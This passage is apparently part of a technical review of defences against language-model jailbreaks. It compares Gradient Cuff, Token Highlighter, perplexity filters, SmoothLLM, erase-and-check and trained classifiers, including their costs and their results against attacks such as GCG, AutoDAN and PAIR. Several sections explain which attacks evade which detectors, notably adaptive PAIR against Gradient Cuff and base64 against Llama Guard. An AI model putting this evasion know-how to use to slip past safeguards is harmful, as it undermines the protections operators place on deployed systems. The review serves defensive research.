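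For LLaMA-2, the headline figure of 88.3% is even less informative on its own, because the sampling step alone reaches 69.8%, which means most of the attacks were already failing before the gradient step.

Keyword scoring also distorts the results. It counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply is gibberish, a polite evasion or an answer to a different question. On undefended Vicuna, this method gives an attack success rate of 76.7%. Hu and colleagues also had two language models judge whether the replies were harmful, and the rates were much lower.

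| Model | Judge | ASR without a detector | ASR with Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GPT-4 | 46.4% | 13.0% |
| Vicuna | LLaMA-Guard | 42.5% | 11.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | GPT-4 | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-Guard | 13.0% | 2.3% |

So about 30% of all attacks on Vicuna drew a reply that contained no refusal phrase but that GPT-4 did not consider a successful jailbreak. This makes the keyword figures less reliable but doesn't count against the detector. By GPT-4's judgments, Gradient Cuff prevents 72% of the successful attacks on Vicuna, slightly more than by the keyword measure, and 83% of those on LLaMA-2. The absolute benefit on LLaMA-2 is modest, however, because only about one attack in six succeeded without the detector.

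Hu and colleagues added a smaller test on two 2024 models not derived from LLaMA, Google's Gemma-7B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They used only GCG strings made for Vicuna and base64 encodings. The GCG strings were a weak test, because Gemma refused 89% of them and Qwen2 76% with no detector. On the base64 prompts, Gradient Cuff raised the refusal rate from 1% to 66% on Gemma and from 3% to 100% on Qwen2. But here too the count relies on keywords, so a small model that cannot decode base64 may produce harmless nonsense that counts as a successful attack.

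### Cost

Each estimate of f takes N replies, and the detector needs one estimate for the original prompt and one for each of the P shifts. The total is

N(P + 1) = 10 × 11 = 110 queries

The queries within a step don't depend on each other's results, so a graphics processor can run many of them at once. Hu and colleagues timed a single prompt ten times on LLaMA-2. It took an average of 0.42 seconds without the detector and 11.2 times as long when the detector ran its queries in batches. On Vicuna, the average rose from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds, and peak memory rose from 26 to 42 gigabytes.

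A prompt that fails the sampling step needs only ten queries and takes 2.3 times the normal running time, but these are the prompts the model refuses. Nearly all harmless prompts pass the sampling step and go through all 110 queries, so the average overhead on ordinary traffic is close to the maximum. The delay can also be far longer on other set-ups. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a latency of 39.76 seconds with Gradient Cuff on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.86 seconds for the bare model.

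An operator who needs to make fewer queries is better off cutting replies before directions. Starting from one direction and five replies per estimate, increasing to seven directions raised the average refusal rate on attacks by 13.7 points, while increasing to twenty replies raised it by 2.6 points. Both changes take the total from 10 queries to 40.

The gradient step also requires access to the model's embeddings. The company that runs a closed model can therefore use Gradient Cuff, but customers with text-only access can run only the sampling step.

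### Attacks designed against the detector

Hu and colleagues also built adaptive versions of three of the attacks, which take the detector into account. The refusal rates below are again at a 5% target and include the model's own refusals.

| Attack | LLaMA-2: ordinary | LLaMA-2: adaptive | Vicuna: ordinary | Vicuna: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
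| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Adaptive GCG barely lowers the refusal rate on either model because most of its prompts still have gradient norms well above the detection threshold. On Vicuna, it reduced the median norm from 876 to 636, but the 25th percentile was 375, nearly three times the threshold. On LLaMA-2, the 25th percentile was 693, against a threshold of 429. This is good evidence that the fragility of GCG strings is hard to remove, at least with the search that Hu and colleagues ran.

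On Vicuna, adaptive PAIR halves the refusal rate, and almost two thirds of the prompts draw a reply with no refusal phrase. Some of those replies may be harmless, as the GPT-4 judgements of the ordinary attacks suggest, so the true success rate is probably lower. Adaptive PAIR is the most damaging attack, and any user could run it because it needs only the system's replies, while adaptive GCG needs the model's weights and knowledge of how the detector works. Adaptive PAIR does no damage on LLaMA-2, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the model's own training to refuse.

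Hu and colleagues call the detector robust to adaptive GCG and the effect of the other two mild, but their main example, PAIR on Vicuna, shows a drop from 69.4% to 35.6%, which is hard to call mild. They also didn't test an adaptive version of AutoDAN, even though AutoDAN had the lowest detection rate on Vicuna among the non-adaptive attacks.

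## Finding and weakening suspicious tokens: Token Highlighter

Gradient Cuff cannot locate the words that make a jailbreak work, and it needs 110 replies to classify most prompts. The same three researchers tried to fix both problems with a second defence, *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024). It finds the tokens that most affect whether the model agrees to a request, shrinks their embeddings, and has the model answer the altered prompt.

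Token Highlighter is based on the observation that successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". If this agreement depends on a few tokens in the prompt, weakening them may restore the refusal.

### From the affirmation loss to an altered prompt

Let x_1, …, x_n be the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and y the fixed sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The affirmation loss is the negative log-probability that the model replies with y:

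L(x) = −log P(y | x_1, …, x_n)

This loss is a sum with one term for each token of y. Suppose y has eleven tokens, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 20% and each later token 90%. The loss is then 1.61 + 10 × 0.105 = 2.66, and "Sure" contributes most of it. If the model were almost certain to refuse, "Sure" would have a tiny probability and the loss would be much higher.

The refusal loss in Gradient Cuff requires sampled replies, but the affirmation loss does not. The program feeds the model the prompt followed by y and reads off the probabilities in one forward pass. These vary smoothly with the embeddings, so backpropagation works, and one backward pass gives the exact gradient for every token. The influence of token i is the length of its part of the gradient:

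Influence(x_i) = ‖∇_{x_i} log P(y | x_1, …, x_n)‖

The program sorts the tokens by influence and selects the top share α. Soft removal then multiplies the selected embeddings by a factor β between 0 and 1:

x′_i = β · x_i if token i is among those selected, and x′_i = x_i otherwise

The model generates its reply from the altered embeddings x′. At β = 1 nothing changes, and at β = 0 the selected embeddings become zero, which Hu and colleagues equate with deleting the tokens. They chose a milder operation because earlier work had found that deletion makes a model noticeably worse at answering harmless requests.

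For a prompt of 40 tokens with the Vicuna settings, α = 0.25 and β = 0.3, the backward pass gives 40 lists of 4,096 slopes. The program reduces each list to one number, its length as a vector, and selects the 40 × 0.25 = 10 tokens with the largest numbers. It then multiplies each selected token's embedding by 0.3, so one that begins (0.02, −0.01, …) becomes (0.006, −0.003, …), which has the same direction but 30% of the length. The model still reads all 40 embeddings, with ten weakened and the other 30 unchanged.

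The exact wording of y matters little. When Hu and colleagues tried two other openings, one of them just "Here is", the average attack success rate on Vicuna stayed between 14.2% and 14.5%.

### What it would take to make a detector

Token Highlighter doesn't classify prompts as jailbreaks or benign. It shrinks the embeddings of a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, whether the prompt is a jailbreak or a request for a cake recipe. It uses only the gradient of the affirmation loss, not its value. The protection comes when the model reads the altered prompt and, if all goes well, refuses it. Soft removal can only restore a refusal that the jailbreak suppressed, so it doesn't help if the model would have answered the request in plain form.

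This makes Token Highlighter hard to compare with a detector. It has no true or false positive rate, and any harm to ordinary users shows up as worse answers rather than false alarms. It also gives the operator no record of which users attempted an attack.

To turn Token Highlighter into a detector, a developer would need a score and a threshold. The affirmation loss would probably be a bad score, because it would be high mainly for requests that the model refuses anyway. The largest influence of any single token in the prompt might work better, if jailbreaks concentrate influence in a few tokens more than harmless prompts do.

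A more promising score is the rise in affirmation loss after soft removal. If shrinking ten tokens raises the loss from 2.66 to 9, the model's agreement depended heavily on those tokens, whereas a rise to only 3 means it did not. Computing this would take one more forward pass, and the developer could set the threshold on harmless prompts, as in Gradient Cuff. In effect, it would test for steepness with one chosen change to the embeddings instead of ten random ones, which would avoid sampling noise. Hu and colleagues did not test any of these scores, so their results don't show how well the scores would separate attacks from harmless prompts.

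### Results on six attacks

Hu and colleagues again tested LLaMA-2 and Vicuna on 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench. They kept the GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP attacks from the Gradient Cuff tests, but replaced base64 and translation with a many-shot attack containing 32 invented exchanges and AIM, a hand-written role-play template. They counted an attack as a success if LLaMA-Guard-2, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, classified the reply as unsafe.

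The Token Highlighter paper measures usefulness on the 805 ordinary instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. GPT-4 compared each of the protected model's answers with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the protected model won. A needless refusal usually loses the comparison, so the win rate reflects false alarms as well as poorer answers.

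The table gives the results on Vicuna. The last column is a control in which the program shrinks randomly chosen tokens.

| | No defence | Token Highlighter | Gradient Cuff | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87% | 14% | 19% | 49% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 1% | 50% | 72% |
| PAIR | 48% | 27% | 26% | 50% |
| TAP | 63% | 38% | 39% | 55% |
| Many-shot | 66% | 0% | 28% | 29% |
| AIM | 85% | 5% | 83% | 75% |
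| Average ASR | 73.0% | 14.2% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Win rate | 77.2% | 69.8% | 73.8% | 74.3% |

The paper contains two different averages for Gradient Cuff. The main text gives 24.3%, as does the version that Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) published at the AAAI conference. The detailed table in the extended version gives 40.8%, which is the correct average of the six rates beside it. At least one figure must be wrong or come from a different run. Token Highlighter's average is lower than both, by 10 points if Gradient Cuff's is 24.3% and by 27 if it is 40.8%.

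If the detailed table is right, the two defences work equally well against PAIR and TAP, whose attacks are fluent text rewritten for each request. Token Highlighter's advantage in that table comes entirely from the other four attacks, especially AutoDAN and AIM. Gradient Cuff barely affects AIM, probably for the same reason that it misses many AutoDAN prompts.

Gradient Cuff also ran with unusual settings. The paper lists μ = 0.25 and four directions, whereas the main experiments in *Gradient Cuff* used μ = 0.02 and ten directions. Unless 0.25 is a misprint, each random shift was 12.5 times as long as in the original, so it is doubtful that the test still measured steepness close to the prompt. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about the detector as first published.

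Hu and colleagues also compared several other defences. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in many copies of the prompt and combines the replies, while Semantic Smoothing combines the replies to summaries of the prompt. Erase Check asks the model whether the prompt, or any of several shortened versions, is harmful. Self Reminder adds instructions to answer responsibly.

| Defence | Vicuna: ASR | Vicuna: win rate | LLaMA-2: ASR | LLaMA-2: win rate |
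|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 77.2% | 11.5% | 76.3% |
| Token Highlighter | 14.2% | 69.8% | 1.8% | 74.7% |
| Gradient Cuff | 40.8% | 73.8% | 1.7% | 74.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 58.5% | 70.5% | 3.2% | 71.6% |
| Self Reminder | 42.7% | 68.4% | 0.2% | 50.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 35.2% | 48.1% | 1.7% | 51.6% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 13.2% | 30.1% | 0.3% | 32.5% |
| Erase Check | 41.7% | 21.1% | 5.0% | 40.7% |

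On Vicuna, only Semantic Smoothing has a lower attack success rate than Token Highlighter, but Semantic Smoothing badly degrades the model's ordinary answers. The defences are hard to compare on LLaMA-2 because only 69 of the 600 attacks succeeded without a defence. Token Highlighter reduced this number to 11 and Gradient Cuff to 10.

All of these rates come from one random seed and one judge, and both choices can greatly affect the results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks in less common languages had a 96.0% success rate when judged by keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model judged them using detailed scoring instructions. When they sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the language model.

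LLaMA-Guard-2 is a better judge than a list of refusal phrases, but its "safe" label covers more than refusals. Weakening ten tokens might cause the model to misinterpret the request and write something harmless but useless, which would also count as a successful defence. One run also can't show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. If every attack had an independent 14.2% chance of success on each try, at least one of ten tries would succeed 78% of the time, but if the same 14.2% of prompts always succeeded and the rest never did, retrying would not help.

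### How much the choice of tokens matters

The random control separates the effect of shrinking tokens from the effect of choosing them well. On Vicuna, shrinking random tokens (presumably with the same α and β) lowers the average attack success rate by 18 points. Choosing them by influence lowers it by another 41 points, so most of the reduction comes from using the gradient to select tokens. Against PAIR, the random control does not lower the success rate, while Token Highlighter cuts it from 48% to 27%.

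On LLaMA-2, the choice of tokens hardly matters. Removing random tokens reduced the number of successful attacks from 69 to 18, and choosing tokens by gradient stopped only seven more. LLaMA-2 refuses so readily that almost any change to a jailbreak seems to be enough to stop it.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that usefulness may depend more on α and β than on which tokens the program shrinks. Their figures suggest that the choice of tokens matters here too. Random removal lowers Vicuna's win rate by 2.9 points, and choosing tokens by influence lowers it by a further 4.5. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 4.5-point gap is only suggestive. LLaMA-2 has a 2.8-point gap in the same direction. These gaps would be expected if high-influence tokens matter to the reply in general, so that weakening them hurts good answers as well as harmful ones.

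### Choosing α and β

A larger α weakens more tokens, and a smaller β weakens each of them further. Both changes generally make attacks less successful and ordinary answers worse. The table gives the average attack success rate on Vicuna, followed by the win rate.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 14.2% / 69.8% | 46.3% / 75.1% | 59.7% / 77.2% |
| α = 0.50 | 8.0% / 58.8% | 33.5% / 73.3% | 54.5% / 75.7% |
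| α = 0.75 | 9.7% / 46.4% | 21.0% / 69.1% | 50.7% / 75.6% |

The defence weakens abruptly as β rises. With α = 0.25, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 triples the average attack success rate. AIM's rate rises from 5% to 85%, the same as with no defence, and AutoDAN's from 1% to 51%. These templates probably have many tokens that push the model towards agreement, so it either still follows the template or does not follow it at all.

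Such a sharp change makes tuning important. Hu and colleagues used β = 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2, saying they wanted to balance safety and usefulness. The table's result for α = 0.25 and β = 0.3 matches the headline result, including the rate for each attack, so they probably chose the settings on the same attacks they used to report the defence's performance. An operator with a new model would have to find β again, and a value slightly too high could remove most of the protection against templates.

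Token Highlighter works on embeddings, so it combines easily with a defence that changes the system prompt. Hu and colleagues added it to one such defence, Self Reminder, on Vicuna.

| Defence | β | ASR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | – | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| With Token Highlighter | 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| With Token Highlighter | 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| With Token Highlighter | 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
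| With Token Highlighter | 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

Attack success again drops sharply between β = 0.4 and 0.3. AIM goes from 57% to 0% and AutoDAN from 33% to 0%, and PAIR and TAP also fall, to 4% and 6%. The combination improves on Self Reminder, as Hu and colleagues say, but at β = 0.5 and 0.4 it is worse on both measures than Token Highlighter alone, which has an attack success rate of 14.2% and a win rate of 69.8%. The combination is worth considering only at 0.3, where it nearly eliminates the six attacks but lowers the win rate by another 16 points.

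*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, tested Token Highlighter on more recent models. It used jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without a defence was 100%. Token Highlighter reduced this to 76% on Mistral-7B, 64% on Qwen2.5-7B, 28% on Llama-3.1-8B and 25% on Gemma-2-9B. The average win rate was 82.9%, almost the same as the 83.2% without a defence.

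Hu and colleagues tuned Token Highlighter to match the success rate of a new defence they were proposing, so these figures don't show the best it can do. At these settings, which ordinary users would hardly notice, it protects against about half of the attacks. The results on Vicuna were similar. At α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, the win rate did not fall, and 59.7% of the attacks succeeded.

### Time, memory and access

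A language model needs roughly one forward pass for each token of its reply. *Attention Slipping* reports that a reply that takes n passes without a defence takes n + 2 with Token Highlighter and 20n with SmoothLLM. A 200-token reply would therefore take roughly 202 passes with Token Highlighter and 4,000 with SmoothLLM. In the earlier comparison, Gradient Cuff, SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing each used about 50 queries per prompt.

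Hu and colleagues also timed the defences on Vicuna with 25 AlpacaEval instructions. Token Highlighter was the only one that combined a short running time with a low attack success rate and a high win rate. The perplexity filter and Self Reminder also need little computation, but neither protects Vicuna well. Token Highlighter's two extra passes cover the whole prompt and run before the reply starts, so the added wait is most noticeable when a user sends a long prompt and wants a short answer.

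The backward pass also takes memory, and Hu and colleagues estimate that Token Highlighter doubles the total requirement. Their formula seems to include a stored gradient for every model parameter. Computing Influence requires gradients only for the prompt's embeddings, so a careful implementation should need much less memory, though it must still keep the intermediate results of the forward pass.

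Access is a harder obstacle, because customers with text-only access to a model can't use Token Highlighter, just as they can't use Gradient Cuff's gradient step. Software for serving models may not support it either. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM Research toolkit that includes Token Highlighter. The toolkit's two other methods work with vLLM, a program for serving language models, but Token Highlighter works only with models loaded directly through Hugging Face's software.

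### Does highlighting explain an attack?

Hu and colleagues also offer the selected tokens as an explanation. After the model refuses, a developer can look at them to see how the jailbreak was supposed to work. In their three GCG examples, all the selected tokens are in the suffix the attack added. In the TAP examples, the selected tokens include parts of the role-play and the instruction to begin the reply with "Sure".

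On harmless prompts, Token Highlighter selects words such as "How", "What" and "Please", and punctuation such as question marks. It gives similar results on plainly worded harmful requests. Because it always selects a fixed share of the tokens, however low their influence, a developer can't treat highlighted words as a sign of an attack and needs another way to establish that the prompt is suspicious. Hu and colleagues recommend the tool only for explaining refusals.

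There is also a question about what influence measures. It is the length of a gradient, and a length has no sign. Suppose the model could give only two replies, agreeing with probability p and refusing with probability 1 − p. Then

∇ log(1 − p) = −(p / (1 − p)) · ∇ log p

The factor p / (1 − p) is the same for every token, so a loss based on refusal would rank the tokens in the same order as one based on agreement. A token with high influence may therefore push the model toward either agreeing or refusing. If the word "poison" makes the model more likely to refuse, it may rank near the top, and shrinking its embedding could make the model more likely to answer.

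A score with a sign is easy to construct. For a small change, shrinking token i alters the log-probability of agreement by about

−(1 − β) · x_i · ∇_{x_i} log P(y | x)

where the dot between x_i and the gradient means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Selecting the tokens with the most negative values would target those whose removal makes agreement less likely. At β = 0.3 the change is large, so the approximation may be poor, and Hu and colleagues did not try it. The random control at least shows that tokens with high influence are, on balance, the right ones to weaken on Vicuna.

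IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a demonstration notebook for the toolkit, computes influence scores for one of the GCG examples without altering the prompt. The five highest-scoring words, including "Sure", all come from the suffix. The sixth is "others", the last word of the harmful request, and "harm" scores lowest. In this example, soft removal would mostly weaken the attack and leave "harm", the most alarming word, intact.

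However, the notebook uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whereas Hu and colleagues had shown this GCG string working on Vicuna. IBM does not show how Qwen replies to it. The attack may fail on Qwen, so the suffix's high scores alone are not evidence that it had any effect.

The notebook's second example is a three-sentence role-play prompt. The sentence that makes the actual request scores highest, and the two that set the scene score lower. This ranking reasonably identifies what the model would be complying with, but it doesn't reveal the role-play as a disguise. In fluent jailbreaks, the request and the disguise may be too interwoven for a ranking of tokens or sentences to separate them.

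The toolkit also contains a general test for explanations of this kind, which alters parts of the input in order of their scores and measures how much the output changes. If the scores are accurate, altering the highest-scoring parts should change the output most. Wei and colleagues report no results of this test for Token Highlighter, so the random control remains the best evidence that the highlighted tokens matter as a group. It provides little evidence about any single word.

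*Attention Slipping* offers a possible explanation for why weakening suspicious tokens helps. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. As GCG improved its suffix on Gemma-2-9B, attention on the harmful request fell from a median of about 0.8 to 0.3 times its level without a suffix. Stronger soft removal raised that attention again and lowered the attack success rate. The explanation is plausible because a model is unlikely to refuse a request that has little influence on its output. But attention and attack success both change with β, so these results don't establish whether the restored attention causes the refusals.

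Some attacks may escape this kind of attribution. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) presents a similar defence for models that read images, using gradients to find critical tokens and then setting those tokens to zero. The paper reports that scores based on output probabilities fail when an attack leaves the model's predicted token unchanged, and its defence uses gradients of the model's internal state instead. Token Highlighter's measure of influence depends on output probabilities, so it could have the same weakness, though nobody has shown this for jailbreaks in text.

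### Attacks designed against Token Highlighter

Hu and colleagues built adaptive versions of GCG and TAP that take the defence into account. Adaptive GCG, which assumes full knowledge of the defence, raised the attack success rate by 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on LLaMA-2. Adaptive TAP raised it by 4 points on Vicuna and 1 on LLaMA-2. They call these increases minor, and they are small in absolute terms, but GCG's success rate on Vicuna started at 14%, so the adaptive version succeeds about 1.7 times as often. TAP's success rate on Vicuna rose from 38% to about 42%.

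With 100 prompts per attack and one seed, increases of 1, 2 or 4 points could be due to chance. These two searches did not break the defence, but the failure of several strong and varied attacks would be stronger evidence that it is robust. The tests did not include Adaptive PAIR, which halved Gradient Cuff's refusal rate on Vicuna.

So are adaptive versions of AutoDAN and AIM, the attacks against which Token Highlighter has its strongest results. Its margin of safety against them may be thin, since at β = 0.4 the unadapted AIM template succeeds as often as it does against an unprotected model.

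## Other jailbreak detectors and later tests

A company that rents a closed model through a text-only interface can't run Token Highlighter or the gradient step of Gradient Cuff. The alternatives need very different levels of access to the model, so access is a good way to narrow the choice.

| What the operator can read or change | Defences that work |
|---|---|
| Only prompts and replies | Perplexity filter with a separate model, SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, trained classifiers such as Llama Guard |
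| Probabilities of the model's next tokens | Single-pass detection, SelfGrader |
| Embeddings | Gradient Cuff |
| Gradients | Token Highlighter, GradSafe, SafeQuant |
| Attention weights | Attention Sharpening |

### A common test on Vicuna

In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu and colleagues tested four of these defences on the six attacks and 100 harmless prompts they used for their own detector. The table gives the share of prompts refused on Vicuna.

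| Prompts | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | LLaMA-Guard-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100.0% | 55.6% | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| AutoDAN | 1.4% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| PAIR | 24.4% | 24.8% | 99.8% | 73.0% |
| TAP | 18.0% | 43.0% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Base64 | 43.0% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 49.0% |
| Translation | 53.6% | 33.8% | 93.1% | 97.5% |
| Average of the six attacks (TPR) | 40.1% | 41.3% | 90.5% | 77.3% |
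| Harmless prompts (FPR) | 5.8% | 0.0% | 86.2% | 4.0% |

Gradient Cuff, with a TPR of 74.3% and an FPR of 3.4%, performs about as well as LLaMA-Guard-2 and much better than the other three. All these TPRs include Vicuna's own refusals, and Vicuna refuses 23.3% of the attacks without a detector. The perplexity filter therefore stops only about 22% of the attacks that Vicuna would have answered, while LLaMA-Guard-2 stops about 70%.

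### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. For a prompt of n tokens, this is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

The gibberish in GCG prompts has a very high perplexity, so the filter rejected all of them. AutoDAN's readable prompts are about as probable as ordinary text, so the filter misses them. Vicuna also rarely refuses them, so the filter and the model together stopped only 1.4%.

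On LLaMA-2, the same filter appears to stop 82.6% of AutoDAN prompts, but these prompts are also readable, so most of the refusals must come from LLaMA-2 itself.

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short gibberish string in a long text. Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with an average of 9. The perplexity is about 20 for the ordinary part and about 55 for the whole prompt, a level that many harmless prompts also reach. A windowed filter computes perplexity separately for short stretches of tokens and uses the highest value. In this example, a window that covers only gibberish scores about 8,100.

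The window makes false alarms more likely, because one odd stretch, such as a serial number or a line of code, is enough to get a harmless prompt rejected. Text that looks like noise to a person also does not always have a high perplexity. On LLaMA-2, only 4.0% of the base64 prompts were refused, perhaps because the model's training data included a lot of base64 text.

Even the perfect score on GCG depends on the threshold. *SelfGrader* tested a perplexity filter that rejected only 0.16% of harmless prompts on Llama-3-8B but let through 62% of the GCG prompts. A perplexity filter makes sense as an extra check for gibberish because it takes little compute, but it offers almost no protection against fluent jailbreaks.

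### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM makes altered copies of the prompt, takes a majority vote over the protected model's replies to them, and either refuses or returns one of those replies. Hu and colleagues used 110 copies to match Gradient Cuff's 110 queries, and replaced 20% of the characters in each copy.

A ten-character stretch survives unchanged in only about 11% of the copies (0.8^10), so many GCG strings break. A long role-play template still makes sense with typing errors, so Vicuna keeps following it. SmoothLLM therefore stopped none of the AutoDAN prompts.

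SmoothLLM's majority vote also records only whether the model refuses most of the altered copies, so it discards how far the refusal rate moves, which Gradient Cuff measures. If the model refuses each altered copy 40% of the time, the chance that refusals win a vote of 110 copies is only about 1%. At 60%, it is about 98%. A prompt whose refusal rate rose from 0% to 40% under all ten of Gradient Cuff's shifts would have a gradient norm of about 405, three times the threshold on Vicuna.

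SmoothLLM's false positive rate of zero is misleading, because the defense makes the model's answers less accurate. A five-letter word stays intact in only a third of the altered copies of a prompt. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, Vicuna scored 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 48.7% with the perplexity filter.

The same damage makes some attacks harmless even when the model doesn't refuse them. When GPT-4 judged the replies, SmoothLLM cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 46.4% to 23.5%, which is better than one would expect from the refusal rates. On LLaMA-2 the rate was 1.9%, slightly below Gradient Cuff's 2.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to requests losing their meaning.

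### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if a safety checker finds the original or any shortened version harmful. If an attacker adds a string to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions should be the bare request.

This gives a guarantee if the program tries every possible deletion and the checker recognises the bare request. But a 50-token prompt has 810 unbroken stretches of up to 20 tokens that could be deleted, and the test allowed at most 109 shortened versions. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks such as PAIR, which rewrite the request, because deleting tokens can't recover the original wording.

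Checking many versions of a prompt makes false alarms likely. If the checker wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, at least one of 110 checks would raise an alarm 86% of the time, which matches the false-alarm rate on Vicuna. But the versions overlap heavily, so the errors are not independent, and Vicuna's error rate as a checker is probably higher than 1.8%.

The high detection rates mean little because the FPR is 86.2%. AutoDAN prompts were refused 67.2% of the time, less often than harmless ones. The checker in this test was Vicuna itself, so the templates may have worked on it as they do on the protected model. A better checker could give very different results, but an operator who has one might get most of the benefit from a single check.

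### Trained classifiers

An operator can put a trained classifier such as Llama Guard in front of any model, including a closed one. This requires memory for the classifier, which had eight billion parameters in this test, but it takes one short query instead of 110.

LLaMA-Guard-2 and Gradient Cuff perform very differently depending on the attack, which their averages in the common test don't show. Excluding base64 prompts, LLaMA-Guard-2's average TPR on Vicuna is 82.9%, and Gradient Cuff's is 69.2%. LLaMA-Guard-2 does especially well on AutoDAN and TAP, where the harmful subject is still readable. On base64 prompts it reached only 49.0% on Vicuna and 4.0% on LLaMA-2, probably because it can't decode most of them. Gradient Cuff only needs to count how often the protected model refuses a prompt, so it doesn't have to interpret the prompt itself.

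The two detectors could therefore work well together. If an operator blocks every prompt that either one flags, the TPR for each attack is at least as high as the better detector's. On these figures, the pair would have an average TPR of at least 88% on Vicuna and an FPR of at most 7.4%.

Combining Gradient Cuff with another defense does not always improve detection. When Hu and colleagues added Self Reminder's instructions to the system prompt, the true positive rate on Vicuna was 63.7%, compared with 66.5% for Gradient Cuff alone at the same target false positive rate.

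A classifier is limited by its training examples and its definition of harm. *SelfGrader* tested Llama Guard on a different set of attacks, and Llama Guard flagged only 30% of the prompts on Llama-3-8B. It missed nearly all the prompts from ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful aim over several innocent-looking turns. This shows that the 77% rate should not be expected on other attacks, but the gap does not measure a decline in performance, because the tests used different attacks and possibly different versions of Llama Guard.

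### Gradients on the model's parameters

Like Token Highlighter, GradSafe, published in 2024, pairs the prompt with an agreeing reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss for that reply. But GradSafe takes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters rather than the prompt's embeddings. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients on certain parameters, which a developer finds by comparing a few safe and unsafe examples. The score is the similarity between a new prompt's gradient and the unsafe pattern on those parameters.

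SafeQuant, presented at NAACL 2025, also looks for patterns in the gradients computed for an agreeing reply. It keeps selected parts of the gradient and rounds them to coarse values. Both methods require a backward pass through the model.

In *SelfGrader*'s tests, GradSafe used about 50 gigabytes of extra memory on Llama-3-8B and ran out of memory on the three other models. It flagged 95% of the AutoDAN prompts but only 22% of the GCG prompts, roughly the reverse of a perplexity filter's results. Overall it flagged 37% of the attacks, but the attack success rate fell only from 10.0% to 9.8%, because the model would have refused nearly all the flagged attacks anyway.

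### Probabilities at the start of the reply

*Gradient Cuff* counts whole replies, but a model's uncertainty can also show in the probabilities of its first few tokens. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a model usually has only one or two likely opening tokens after a harmless prompt, while a jailbreak tends to spread the probability over more tokens.

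Entropy measures this spread. If two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.20. If four tokens have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 1.28. The detector does not use entropy directly. At each of the first five positions of the reply, it takes the negative log-probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens:

h_i = −log p_i

This gives 250 numbers, which a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, uses to label the prompt as an attack or harmless. The detector needs only the start of one reply, so it takes far less compute than Gradient Cuff. It can also work through an interface that returns some token probabilities, and Candogan and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

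This method needs examples of attacks on the protected model, whereas Gradient Cuff needs only harmless prompts to set a threshold. For Vicuna, the training set contained 200 GCG, 200 AutoDAN and 185 PAIR prompts. The test set was mostly more prompts from the same three attacks, so high detection rates are only weak evidence that the method would detect a new kind of jailbreak. The GPT-4 test set contained just 40 attacks.

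Five out of six harmless prompts in the main test sets came from QNLI, a collection of tasks in which the model classifies whether a sentence answers a question. Requests for stories or advice allow many more sensible ways to begin a response than these tasks do, so an operator should measure false alarms on such requests separately.

The method is most likely to miss a jailbreak that makes the model agree without hesitation, because the model's opening probabilities could then look just like those for a harmless request. The classifier may still pick up other differences, but hesitation would no longer explain how it works.

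### Attention as a signal

A jailbreak can also be observed through the model's attention. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu and colleagues found that successful GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot attacks lower the attention on the harmful request relative to its level without the jailbreak text.

This relative attention is useful for studying attacks, but it isn't a ready-made detector. The researchers could compute it only because they knew which words formed the harmful request. An operator with a new prompt would first have to find those words, which is most of the difficulty in detecting a jailbreak.

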